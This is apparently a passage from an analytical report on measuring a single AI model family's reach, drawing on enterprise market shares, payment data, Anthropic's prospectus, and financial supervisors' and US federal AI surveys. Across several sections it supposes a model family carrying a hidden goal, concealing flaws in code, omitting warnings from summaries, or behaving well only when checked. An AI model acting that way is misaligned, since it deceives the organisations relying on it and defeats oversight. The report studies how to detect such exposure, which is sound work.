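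Wang and colleagues also give rare data on which versions companies run. Of OpenAI's customers, 46% had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro in production, meaning in everyday use rather than on trial. Of Anthropic's, 75% had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production. Since 78% of the surveyed companies used OpenAI in production and 44% used Anthropic, about 36% of all surveyed companies were running one or both of the GPT-5.2 models, and 33% were running one or both of the Claude models. A flaw confined to the newest models would have reached nearly as many companies through Claude as through GPT, even though far more companies used GPT overall.

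### How concentrated the market is

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four firms of equal size score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Menlo's three largest shares give:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

That leaves 12% of the market. AIgazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* gives Meta 8%, which adds 64 and brings the index to 2,834. The remaining 4% could add at most 16. Dividing 10,000 by 2,834 shows that the market is as concentrated as one shared equally by about 3.5 developers.

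The index is also the probability, about 28%, that two dollars of API spending picked at random went to the same developer. The smuggling in the earlier port example required copies of one model in all three jobs. If the port chose a supplier for each job independently, with chances equal to Menlo's shares, one developer would get all three jobs about 9% of the time. Real buyers don't choose this way, and the true chance could be much higher, because a port that bought everything from one software company might well get the same model three times.

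The market in Wang and colleagues' survey is more concentrated, with OpenAI's 56% share alone contributing 3,136 points. Menlo's estimates show coding to be even more concentrated, since the squares of Anthropic's 54% and OpenAI's 21% already add up to 3,357.

However, the index is the same whichever company holds each share. Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI, 12% for Anthropic and 7% for Google, and these three shares alone give an index of 2,693. The market was therefore about as concentrated in 2023 as in 2025, or more so, but the largest family had changed from GPT to Claude. Someone worried about a hidden goal in one particular family would need to know that family's share, because the index does not show this change.

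### Companies that use more than one family

A company may use several model families, so shares of users can add up to more than 100%, unlike shares of spending. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 78% of companies use OpenAI and 44% use Anthropic. These shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the companies must use both, and at most 44% can. If companies' decisions about the two developers were unrelated, about 34% would use both (0.78 × 0.44).

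Wang and colleagues also cite a panel run by the data firm YipitData, in which about 85% of roughly 1,000 companies used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. By the same arithmetic, between 40% and 55% of the companies used both. The panel includes companies that bought either firm's applications as well as its API.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for US businesses, can measure the overlap directly because it sees whom its customers pay. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 35.9% of businesses on Ramp paid OpenAI in January 2026, 19.5% paid Anthropic and 16% paid both. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Anthropic was growing mostly by selling to companies that already had GPT and were keeping it.

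Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, with 34.4% of businesses on Ramp to OpenAI's 32.3%. Of the businesses that used either, 52% used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), which works out at about 23% of all businesses on Ramp. By September, 43.8% of businesses paid for Anthropic, 40.6% paid for OpenAI and 55.9% paid for any AI at all, Kharazian reported in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 84.4%, so at least 28.5% of businesses must have been paying both companies. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic's share rose to 44.8% in October and OpenAI's did not change.

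These numbers don't form a consistent series because Ramp changed how it tracks vendors, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. Kharazian originally put OpenAI at about 36% around the turn of the year. Later figures from the index, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), put it at 40.6% in October 2025 and the same a year later. Ramp also shares investors with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker lists ten, including Coatue and the Singaporean fund GIC.

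| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Largest developer | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 495 US decision-makers, November 2025 | API spending | Anthropic, 40% | Invests in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at Global 2000 companies, published January 2026 | Spending on models | OpenAI, about 56% | Employer invests in OpenAI |
| Ramp | US businesses that pay through Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses that made any payment | Anthropic, 43.8% | Shares investors with Anthropic |

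Payments are harder to misreport than survey answers, but they miss several kinds of use. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that Ramp's index shows which developers a company pays, not how much it uses their products. Inc. Russia adds that free tools and employees' personal subscriptions may not appear, and that Ramp's customers are more digital than American businesses in general. A company that buys Claude through AWS might be counted only as an Amazon customer. Bundling could also explain why only 4.5% of businesses on Ramp paid Google for AI in January, although Menlo put Google's share of API spending at 21%.

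Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI at all depend just as much on how use is measured. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Nathan Benaich (2026), an AI investor, compares Ramp's 55.9% with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. He explains that McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about use, while Ramp checked whether businesses had paid for AI during the month.

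The overlap matters for safety because a second model family in the same company might detect what the first is doing. Even by the lowest estimate from Wang and colleagues' survey, half of the companies using Anthropic also use OpenAI. But Kharazian describes companies where engineers prefer one model and the sales team uses another, and Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in customer support and Anthropic ahead in software development. A GPT model answering customers' emails can't detect a flaw that a Claude model hides in the company's code.

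Using both families should make it easier to replace one of them, though the evidence on switching is mixed. In January, each developer was losing about 4% of its customers on Ramp per month, and Kharazian ruled out large-scale switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. By May, Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Wang and colleagues say that switching costs are rising among large companies, and that many of them keep older OpenAI models because these work well enough. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cites a survey of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, in which 47% predicted that their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day.

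### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. That makes a prospectus better evidence than a survey by a shareholder, though it covers only one company and uses that company's own categories. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026.

In the year to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Over 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million and about 250 at least $10 million. The $100,000-plus customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and more than 30% of the Global 2000.

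This is the strongest published evidence that a large share of big companies use one model family, but $100,000 is a small sum for companies of this size. The large companies in Wang and colleagues' survey each spent about $7 million a year on models, so a company could reach the threshold by spending 1.4% of an average model budget with Anthropic. A company above the threshold might use Claude to write half of its software or only to summarise documents for one department.

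Wang and colleagues found that 44% of the companies in their survey were using Anthropic in production around the start of 2026. Nine months later, after very fast growth, the prospectus put the share of the whole Global 2000 spending at least $100,000 at only "more than 30%". The difference may arise because some companies use Claude in production but spend less than that. It may also arise because the survey sample was not random and, as Wang and colleagues warn, may over-represent the companies furthest ahead with AI.

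Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a tiny fraction of its customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a private research firm's profile that draws on an amended prospectus of 2 November, reports that 11,900 large customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, none for more than 10%. ITPro reports that two customers accounted for 12% each in 2025.

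Anthropic did not name the five, and Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time. If some of the five sell software built on Claude, as Cursor does, the number of customers greatly understates the number of organisations the family reaches. A contract-review company with 3,000 law firms as clients would count as one Anthropic customer, and it could move all 3,000 to another model family at once. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Lawyers who use Spellbook may therefore have switched model families while keeping the same software.

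Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies' marketplaces. These brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express, though ITPro gives the last figure for January to September. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put the 2025 sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion. A study that looked only for payments to the developer could miss marketplace sales. They are a measurable minimum for hidden dependence, because they leave out use of the models inside other companies' products.

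Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million of that $2.16 billion to cloud providers in fees. Anthropic records the fees as an expense, so the full $2.16 billion counts as revenue. A developer that subtracted them first would report about $1.81 billion for the same use, which is one reason two developers' sales figures may not be comparable.

Ranking model families by revenue can also reverse their order by number of users. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Sacra. OpenAI, which was serving 1.2 billion people a week, told investors to expect $35 billion for the whole year, according to a Financial Times report that Freedom Bunker cites. On these figures, Claude was earning more than GPT by late 2026 with a much smaller audience. Neither revenue nor audience size settles which family had the larger footprint, since a person asking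 for a recipe and a company rebuilding its payment system each count as one user.

### What spending leaves out

Suppose an insurer spends $1,000 a month on a model that assesses claims, and a clerk approves each decision before the insurer pays. The insurer then lets the model pay claims without approval. The bill stays the same, but the model has gone from having no authority over payments to having full authority. None of the surveys or accounts described so far would show this change.

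Ramp's economists reasoned that if AI agents worked without waiting for people, companies' use of models would be spread more evenly across the week than their other business. An even spread would put a seventh of use, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% of ordinary card transactions made on Sundays. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

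The data support the claim about who starts the work better than the claim about supervision. A programmer who starts an agent on Tuesday morning may accept everything it produces without reading it. An agent that pays suppliers without supervision will still be most active on weekdays if the invoices arrive on weekdays. The weekday pattern is evidence against the idea that many agents were running companies' software projects through the weekend, but it doesn't show how many of the agents' weekday actions a person approved.

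Menlo found that only 16% of the deployments in large companies, and 27% of those in startups, were true agents, which it defined as systems in which a model plans, acts, observes the result and adapts. Most of the rest followed fixed steps around a single call to a model. These figures describe how complicated the systems were, which is at best loosely related to how much authority they had. An agent may need permission before every action, while a program with fixed steps can have full authority, as when it uses a model to judge whether a loan application looks genuine and automatically rejects it if the answer is no.

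Spending is an unreliable guide even to the quantity of work, because prices change. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the average price businesses paid per million tokens (a token is usually a short word or part of one) at $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 that summer. This was a fall of 41%, so the same budget could buy about 70% more tokens. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that AI spending rose by 1.65% in October while the average price fell by 21%. If all of the spending had gone on tokens, the number of tokens bought would have risen by almost 29%.

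Prices also vary within a family. According to Sacra, a million tokens of output costs $10 from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1, so the same spending buys five times as much text from Sonnet as from Fable. Some important work also costs very little. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, and had helped identify an enzyme system. Even if every token had been billed at Fable 5.1's output price, this would have cost $10,500. Spending the same amount on customer service chat would add as much to Anthropic's market share.

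Spending is also concentrated, with 1% of the businesses on Ramp accounting for 80% of the money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Inc. Russia reports that the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1% spent about $10,200. Technology companies, financial firms and venture-backed startups make up much of the top group. A developer's share of spending therefore reflects its position among a few hundred heavy users. Ramp's count of paying businesses is a better measure of how widely the developer's models have spread.

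### Counting AI's work in software

Spending is heaviest in software. In October 2026, engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending whose purpose Ramp could identify, according to Inc. Russia. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, so the mix of sectors behind a single market share can change within months. Menlo found that half of developers used AI coding tools daily in late 2025.

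Software is also the sector where outsiders have the best chance of counting AI's work directly. Programmers record each change to a program as a commit, and propose changes to a shared program in a pull request, which others can review before accepting it. Some coding agents put their name on the commits and pull requests they create. Datasets such as AIDev gather the labelled pull requests, so a researcher can count how many each agent proposed and check what share people accepted. These counts are closer to a measure of footprint than a dollar figure is. They also give some information about authority, since a pull request accepted without review took effect without a person's judgement.

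The labels have two large gaps. Some AI-written commits have no label, and some labels name a tool but not the model that wrote the code. In an invented example, AI wrote 300 of a company's commits in a month. Claude Code labelled 50, GitHub Copilot 40 and Cursor 30, and the other 180 have no label because programmers pasted the code from a chat window or deleted the agent's name. Counting only labelled commits would give Claude 50 of 120, or 42%. But Copilot and Cursor can both run models from several developers, and any model could have written the unlabelled code. Claude's true share of the AI-written commits could therefore be anything from 17%, if it wrote only the 50 that carry its name, to 100%, if it also wrote all the rest.

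A coding tool's name may not reveal which model wrote the code. Menlo credits part of Cursor's success to letting programmers use new models such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 as soon as they came out. Cursor has also built its own models, and Sacra reports that one of them, Composer 2.5, is based on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Three commits labelled "Cursor" could therefore come from Claude, GPT and a descendant of Kimi. Public datasets also leave out private code, which would normally include the programs that a bank or an electricity company depends on.

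Other records show which model was used. Langfuse sells software that logs an application's requests to AI models so that programmers can diagnose faults. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) used billions of these records from more than 20,000 organisations, covering October 2024 to September 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI had 55.3%, Google 13.1% and Anthropic 7.3%, with the remaining 24.3% spread over many smaller models.

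Menlo had put Anthropic at 32% of the enterprise market that summer, more than four times Langfuse's figure. Langfuse's data covers only teams that use its cloud service, not those that run its software on their own machines, and large coding companies may well have their own monitoring. The measures also differ, because a count of requests gives no extra weight to an expensive model. If a team sent 90 short questions to a cheap GPT model and 10 long programming tasks to Claude, most of its spending might go to Anthropic even though 90% of its logged requests went to GPT. Both figures are valid, but treating either as Claude's footprint could produce an error of a factor of four.

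OpenRouter, a service that routes requests from many applications to many developers' models, ranks the models by the tokens they process. In the week ending 18 August 2026, the cheap model GPT-5.6 Luna was third and Claude Opus 5 was ninth, according to Sacra, which also notes OpenRouter's warning that tokens do not translate directly into requests, users or spending. OpenRouter ranks each model separately, so a family whose customers are spread over five versions can look smaller than one whose customers all use the same version.

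OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Menlo, which has invested in the company, treats it as an indicator of what startups and independent programmers use. Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi were gaining quickly there in 2025, while Menlo found that they handled just 1% of large companies' API use that year. Anyone can also download these models and run them on their own computers, where neither a routing service nor the models' developers would see the work.

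Developers have the fullest records of how their own models are used. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) uses the company's data on its business customers to describe growth across industries and countries. No outside survey could match its detail, but OpenAI chooses what to publish and cannot see what the same customers do with Claude or Gemini. Developers also have less detailed records of sales through cloud services. Anthropic, for example, cannot read requests made through Bedrock.

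A developer's use of its own models is largely missing from sales figures because it does not buy them from itself. Sacra cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's 15-person chip team was using Claude for engineering and design in November 2026. If a model family can gain power by helping to build its successors and the machines they run on, that team's use could matter more than that of thousands of paying customers, but it would add nothing to Anthropic's revenue or its share in any of these surveys.

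## What financial supervisors have measured

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that check whether banks, insurers and investment firms are run safely. They can ask a firm how important each use of AI is to it and whether a person approves the results, which spending data does not show. Their surveys therefore come closer to measuring AI's reach, although supervisors have mostly counted suppliers rather than model families.

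### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, though its decisions do not bind them. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists figures these authorities could collect about AI. The report draws on an early 2025 survey of FSB members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

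To judge whether dependence on AI suppliers could threaten the financial system, the FSB looks mainly at criticality, concentration and substitutability.

| Property | Question | Some of the FSB's indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Would a failure of the service seriously impair the institution? | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical applications from outside suppliers; AI services listed in recovery plans |
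| Concentration | How many services depend on one supplier or a few? | Number of critical services that one supplier or closely connected suppliers support; market shares of model, cloud, hardware and data suppliers |
| Substitutability | How easily could the institution change supplier? | Cost and performance of rival services; estimated cost and time of switching; number of competitive suppliers |

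Reliance on a shared supplier is dangerous when many banks use it for critical work and can't replace it quickly. If fifty banks draft their newsletters with the same model, a failure would barely hurt them. If they used it to screen payments and needed a year to replace it, one failure could hold up payments across a country.

The FSB also distinguishes direct indicators from proxies, which give only indirect evidence. An inventory of a bank's AI uses is a direct indicator of adoption, while patents, job advertisements and technology budgets are proxies. The FSB does not sort the indicators in the table this way, but the distinction applies to them too. A register of critical services records actual dependence, while public rankings of models by price and performance are only indirect evidence of how easily a bank could switch, since the bank may need to test a cheaper and better model for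 a year before using it.

The FSB has only proxies for market correlations, meaning many institutions buying or selling together. It would like to measure how AI models interact, or to observe them in stress tests, but no such data exist. One proxy it suggests is the number of institutions using each widely used pre-trained model. Of all the FSB's indicators, this would come closest to showing how far one model family had spread through finance. The FSB also cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volumes, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Their method links a single model family to market activity without needing firms to disclose which models they use.

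Financial authorities do not yet collect most of this information. Fewer than half of those that responded gather monitoring data every year, and none more often. The FSB found little evidence that any were examining substitutability in depth. The few that assess criticality tend to rely on each institution's own judgement. Voluntary surveys may attract unrepresentative firms, and model developers are usually outside financial supervisors' remit.

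Inconsistent definitions also cause errors. Some firms that modify a supplier's model report the result as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. If five banks fine-tune GPT for customer complaints and three of them report it as an internal model, a supervisor counting third-party models would find GPT at only two banks.

These indicators are also poorly suited to the safety question because criticality measures the harm that would follow if a service stopped, while a misaligned system does harm while it is running. A bank could manage for a week without the assistant that summarises its executives' email, so the assistant is not critical in the FSB's sense. But the assistant could still read confidential plans every day and leave a warning out of a summary. A footprint should include that access.

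The FSB uses the term "misaligned AI" for any system whose objectives, outputs or decisions depart from the standards its developers or users intended. The term covers both a chatbot that invents an interest rate and a system that pursues its own goals. The FSB concludes that specific indicators of misalignment are hard to identify for now, and suggests that authorities look at institutions' model inventories and risk management.

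### British surveys in 2024 and 2026

Britain has some of the most detailed public figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. It defines AI broadly, as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include GPT and Claude, accounted for only 17% of the uses firms reported. The most common type, at 32%, was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many simple decision rules and has long been used for tasks such as scoring loans.

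The Bank asked each firm to list its top three outside suppliers of cloud services, models and data. The three most frequently named cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of all mentions of cloud suppliers. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of mentions in their category, up from 18% in 2022.

The Bank of England published the fourth edition of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October. The law firm Lewis Silkin's account of the results, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), puts the top three model suppliers at 54% and the top three cloud suppliers at 79%.

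| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| General-purpose or generative models | 17% of uses | 56% of systems |
| AI from outside suppliers | 33% of uses | 39% of systems |
| Top three model suppliers | 44% of named suppliers | 54% of reported relationships |
| Top three cloud suppliers | 73% of named suppliers | 79% of reported relationships |

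The two editions are not directly comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, and that most detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. The 2024 figure covers suppliers of any kind of AI model, while the 2026 figure covers suppliers of model APIs. The rise from 44% to 54% may therefore reflect the changed question as well as growing concentration.

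### What the top-three share can tell us

A figure of 44% for three suppliers does not reveal how large the biggest one is. If the three were equal, each would have 44 ÷ 3, or about 15%. If the second and third were tiny, the largest could have almost 44%. Both of these invented markets fit the published result:

| | Largest | Second | Third | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even market | 15% | 15% | 14% | 56% |
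| Lopsided market | 40% | 2% | 2% | 56%, split among 28 suppliers |

The same reasoning puts the largest model supplier's share in 2026 between 18% and 54%. A good survey by two regulators thus leaves a threefold range, which does not account for which model family the supplier sells.

The published figure allows an even wider range for the share of firms that use the largest supplier, from about one in seven to all of them, because a firm could name up to three suppliers in 2024. Suppose 100 firms answered the question. If each named one supplier, there would be 100 mentions, and the top three could have 44% of them even if the largest served only 15 firms. If each named three, there would be 300 mentions. All 100 firms could then name the largest supplier and 16 could name each of the next two, which also brings the top three to 44%.

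Counting mentions also gives every relationship the same weight. A bank that spends £1,000 a year with a developer adds as much to the count as one that spends £10 million. This may help explain why the top three had 54% of British relationships in 2026, while Menlo's top three had 88% of US businesses' API spending in 2025.

A supplier's name may not identify the model family, since a bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock could reasonably answer "Amazon". The Bank asked firms for suppliers' names, so it can presumably calculate the largest supplier's share and the number of firms that named it. Publishing those figures would solve part of the problem. To estimate a family's reach, the Bank would also need to know which model runs in each system, how much that system matters and who approves what it does.

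### Importance and authority in finance

The surveys also measure the importance of uses, but they don't break the results down by model family. Firms rate each use's materiality, based on factors such as the money or number of customers involved and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. In 2024, they rated 16% of all uses as highly material, and the same share of uses from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided about a third of all uses, so they also provided about a third of the highly material ones.

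According to Lewis Silkin, by 2026 outside suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems but 53% of those rated highly material, meaning most important to the firms' work. If these figures are right, a system from an outside supplier was about 1.8 times as likely to be highly material as one built in-house. Firms rate their own systems, so two banks might rate the same one differently.

The top ten respondents had 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. In principle, a supplier with only those ten customers could provide most of the highly material systems while accounting for a small share of supplier relationships, so counting relationships could almost entirely miss its importance.

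The Bank of England reported in 2024 that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In 2026, 80% of firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions for people to decide on and carry out. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned deployments included.

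The first 2% is a share of uses and the second a share of firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same. Neither measures the share of decisions made autonomously. If a bank had 49 systems that draft documents and one that blocks suspicious card payments without human approval, only 2% of its systems would be autonomous, but that one system might make a million decisions a year, far more than the staff make with the help of the other 49.

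Even so, this is much better evidence about authority than the weekday pattern in Ramp's payment data, because the Bank asked firms directly. It counts against the idea that AI was already moving large amounts of money through British finance without human approval. It is weaker evidence that people would catch a bad recommendation. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding. For systems from outside suppliers, only 24% did, and most relied instead on the supplier's assurances and their contracts. An employee who doesn't know how a system reached its recommendation may approve it without really checking it.

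Firms also widely reported approving and reviewing AI before launch, but continuing monitoring and periodic reviews were much less common. Checks before launch suit faults that show up in testing, but they would do less against a system like Cotra's Alex, which behaves well whenever it expects to be checked.

Supervisors have paid less attention to substitutability. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. Switching between two models on the same cloud may be much easier than leaving the cloud, so these answers are weak evidence of how long a bank would need to replace GPT with Claude.

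Surveys in other countries produced similar but less detailed results. The FSB reports that Switzerland's regulator found in 2024 that over 90% of the institutions using AI used generative chatbots from AI firms. The regulator also found that many smaller institutions depended entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. Japan's regulator found that many firms used AI from vendors, and that some chose open-source models to avoid depending on one supplier.

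### European data and European fears

In the euro area, nearly nine in ten significant banks were using generative AI by autumn 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The figure does not break adoption down by model family.

In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), which brings together recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and other research. The figures in EconoTimes' news report on the paper, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), mostly concern adoption. About 20% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. In the United States, use was higher in finance, information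 technology and professional services than in manufacturing. The ECB's researchers cautioned that surveys with different definitions, samples and questions are not directly comparable.

They also built an indicator of how exposed companies are to AI's opportunities and risks, and found that a sizeable share were exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. A bank can be exposed through its borrowers even if it doesn't use AI itself. If it has lent heavily to fifty software companies that all build on the same model, and the model's developer triples its prices, all fifty borrowers may be in trouble at once. An inventory of the bank's own AI would not reveal this dependence.

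The ECB's paper measures automation using Anthropic's figures on its own product, Claude. Users handed the task to Claude, instead of working on it together, in 27% of task-oriented conversations on Claude's website in January 2025 and 39% in August. These figures exclude other model families and software that calls Claude through an API. They also do not measure how much authority Claude has, since users may still check the result before acting on it.

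The paper also warns, beyond these measurements, that banks and funds could face shared risks from the same technology even if they use it for different tasks, and that they rely on a small group of model and cloud suppliers. The shared risk is plausible because a model that misreads a certain kind of document would do so in both credit scoring and investment research. But none of the adoption or automation figures measures any supplier's share of European finance. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

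The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which includes the paper as a special feature, likewise warns in its foreword of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". The ECB found that about a third of cyber incidents at euro area banks between early 2025 and September 2026 came from outside suppliers, mainly of IT systems, according to a Reuters report in Income Magazine's *BCE*. Malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major incidents, and most had little impact. These incidents show that suppliers' faults reach banks, but they involve IT suppliers in general and are not a count of AI failures.

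The same report describes a trade-off in outsourcing to large suppliers. It may make a bank more secure, because these suppliers often have privileged access to the newest AI models and the skill to use them for defence. It also deepens the bank's dependence on companies based mostly outside the EU. A bank could therefore have a good reason to outsource in a way that increases one model family's reach.

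The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, has worked mainly on how AI could cause harm. A report from its scientific advisers, ESRB (2025), covers AI's use in European finance, the sources of systemic risk and possible policies. In a shorter note, SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the advisers say they examined how AI's properties could interact with those sources of risk, and acknowledge that AI's longer-term economic effects are uncertain. This kind of analysis can identify what supervisors should measure, but it does not measure any model family's reach.

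Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and chairs the ESRB, also said in a September 2026 speech that most current uses of AI involve limited autonomy, but that agents are starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. The Brussels Times also reports the concern that firms relying on similar models could react in the same way. By late 2025, the FSB had found little empirical evidence that such correlations affect market outcomes. Supervisors have not ruled out the danger because they say they lack the data to detect it. Even a perfect measure of such reactions would cover only correlated failure and would not detect coordinated action.

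### Legal measures of reach

European law contains one measure that applies to models themselves. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which places extra duties on its developer. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include computing power, capabilities, the number of registered users, and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes such an impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

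The Act's threshold of 10,000 business users is closer to a measure of reach than its better-known test, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model can meet that test before anyone has used it. But the user threshold does not distinguish a model with 11,000 business users from one with a million, or reflect what each business does with the model.

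Whether the threshold is reached also depends on whether users are counted per model or per family. Suppose 8,000 European businesses use each of a developer's three models, and no business uses more than one. The family has 24,000 business users, but none of its models reaches the threshold. If the Commission treated all three as one model because they came from the same large pre-training run, the combined model would far exceed it. The count can also understate dependence, because a software vendor may be a single registered user however many firms use its product.

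Laws on critical suppliers take a different approach by designating companies. In Britain, the Treasury can name a company a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then demand information from the company and set requirements for the services it provides to financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has a similar arrangement and also requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. European authorities use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many institutions rely on a supplier, how important those institutions are, whether the supplier supports critical functions and how easily the institutions could replace it. These criteria are close to the FSB's three properties.

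The first EU list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's July 2026 list named cloud firms. Some of these companies also develop models, as Google does with Gemini, but they are listed for the services they provide to finance. The lists do not record how far any model family has spread.

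Designating a cloud company can still give supervisors some information about the models it sells. If twenty banks use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a supervisor that oversees AWS could ask how many financial customers use Claude and how quickly AWS could offer them an alternative. The supervisor would miss banks that buy directly from Anthropic. It would also have no reason to ask about hospitals, ports and ministries that use the same model, because its powers concern the financial system. A model family used widely in government but little in banking could therefore look unimportant to every financial supervisor in Europe.

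## Government and infrastructure records

Governments publish more about their own use of AI than private companies usually do. In the United States, the published records include purchasing agreements, defence contracts and a yearly list of AI uses, and some of them name a product or developer.

### The US inventory of AI uses

US law requires federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, and the White House Office of Management and Budget combines the lists. Its 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, each describing one use, such as summarising patients' records. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) counted 710 entries for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024 in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*.

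Part of this growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman said the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA had started to include research projects it previously left out.

Many of the entries also describe AI that is not in everyday use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private register built from OMB's file, lists 1,040 deployed uses, 1,479 that agencies had not yet deployed, 440 pilots and 314 that agencies had retired. The other 338 entries have no stage listed. The deployed uses are the right starting point for measuring a model family's present reach.

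The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their AI use cases, and other agencies can leave out national security systems. Some civilian agencies have been slow to comply. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, although it had used AI since at least 2021.

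### Why nobody can count the entries by family

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field in the inventory. The only field for a supplier is "Vendor(s) Name, if applicable", which is attached to a question about whether the agency bought the system or built it. There is no field for the model's developer, family or version, although an agency may mention them in its description of the use.

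Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 102 uses of some version of Microsoft's Copilot (2.8% of all entries) and 25 of Claude (0.7%), most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. These counts include only entries that named the products, and agencies may have used them far more often.

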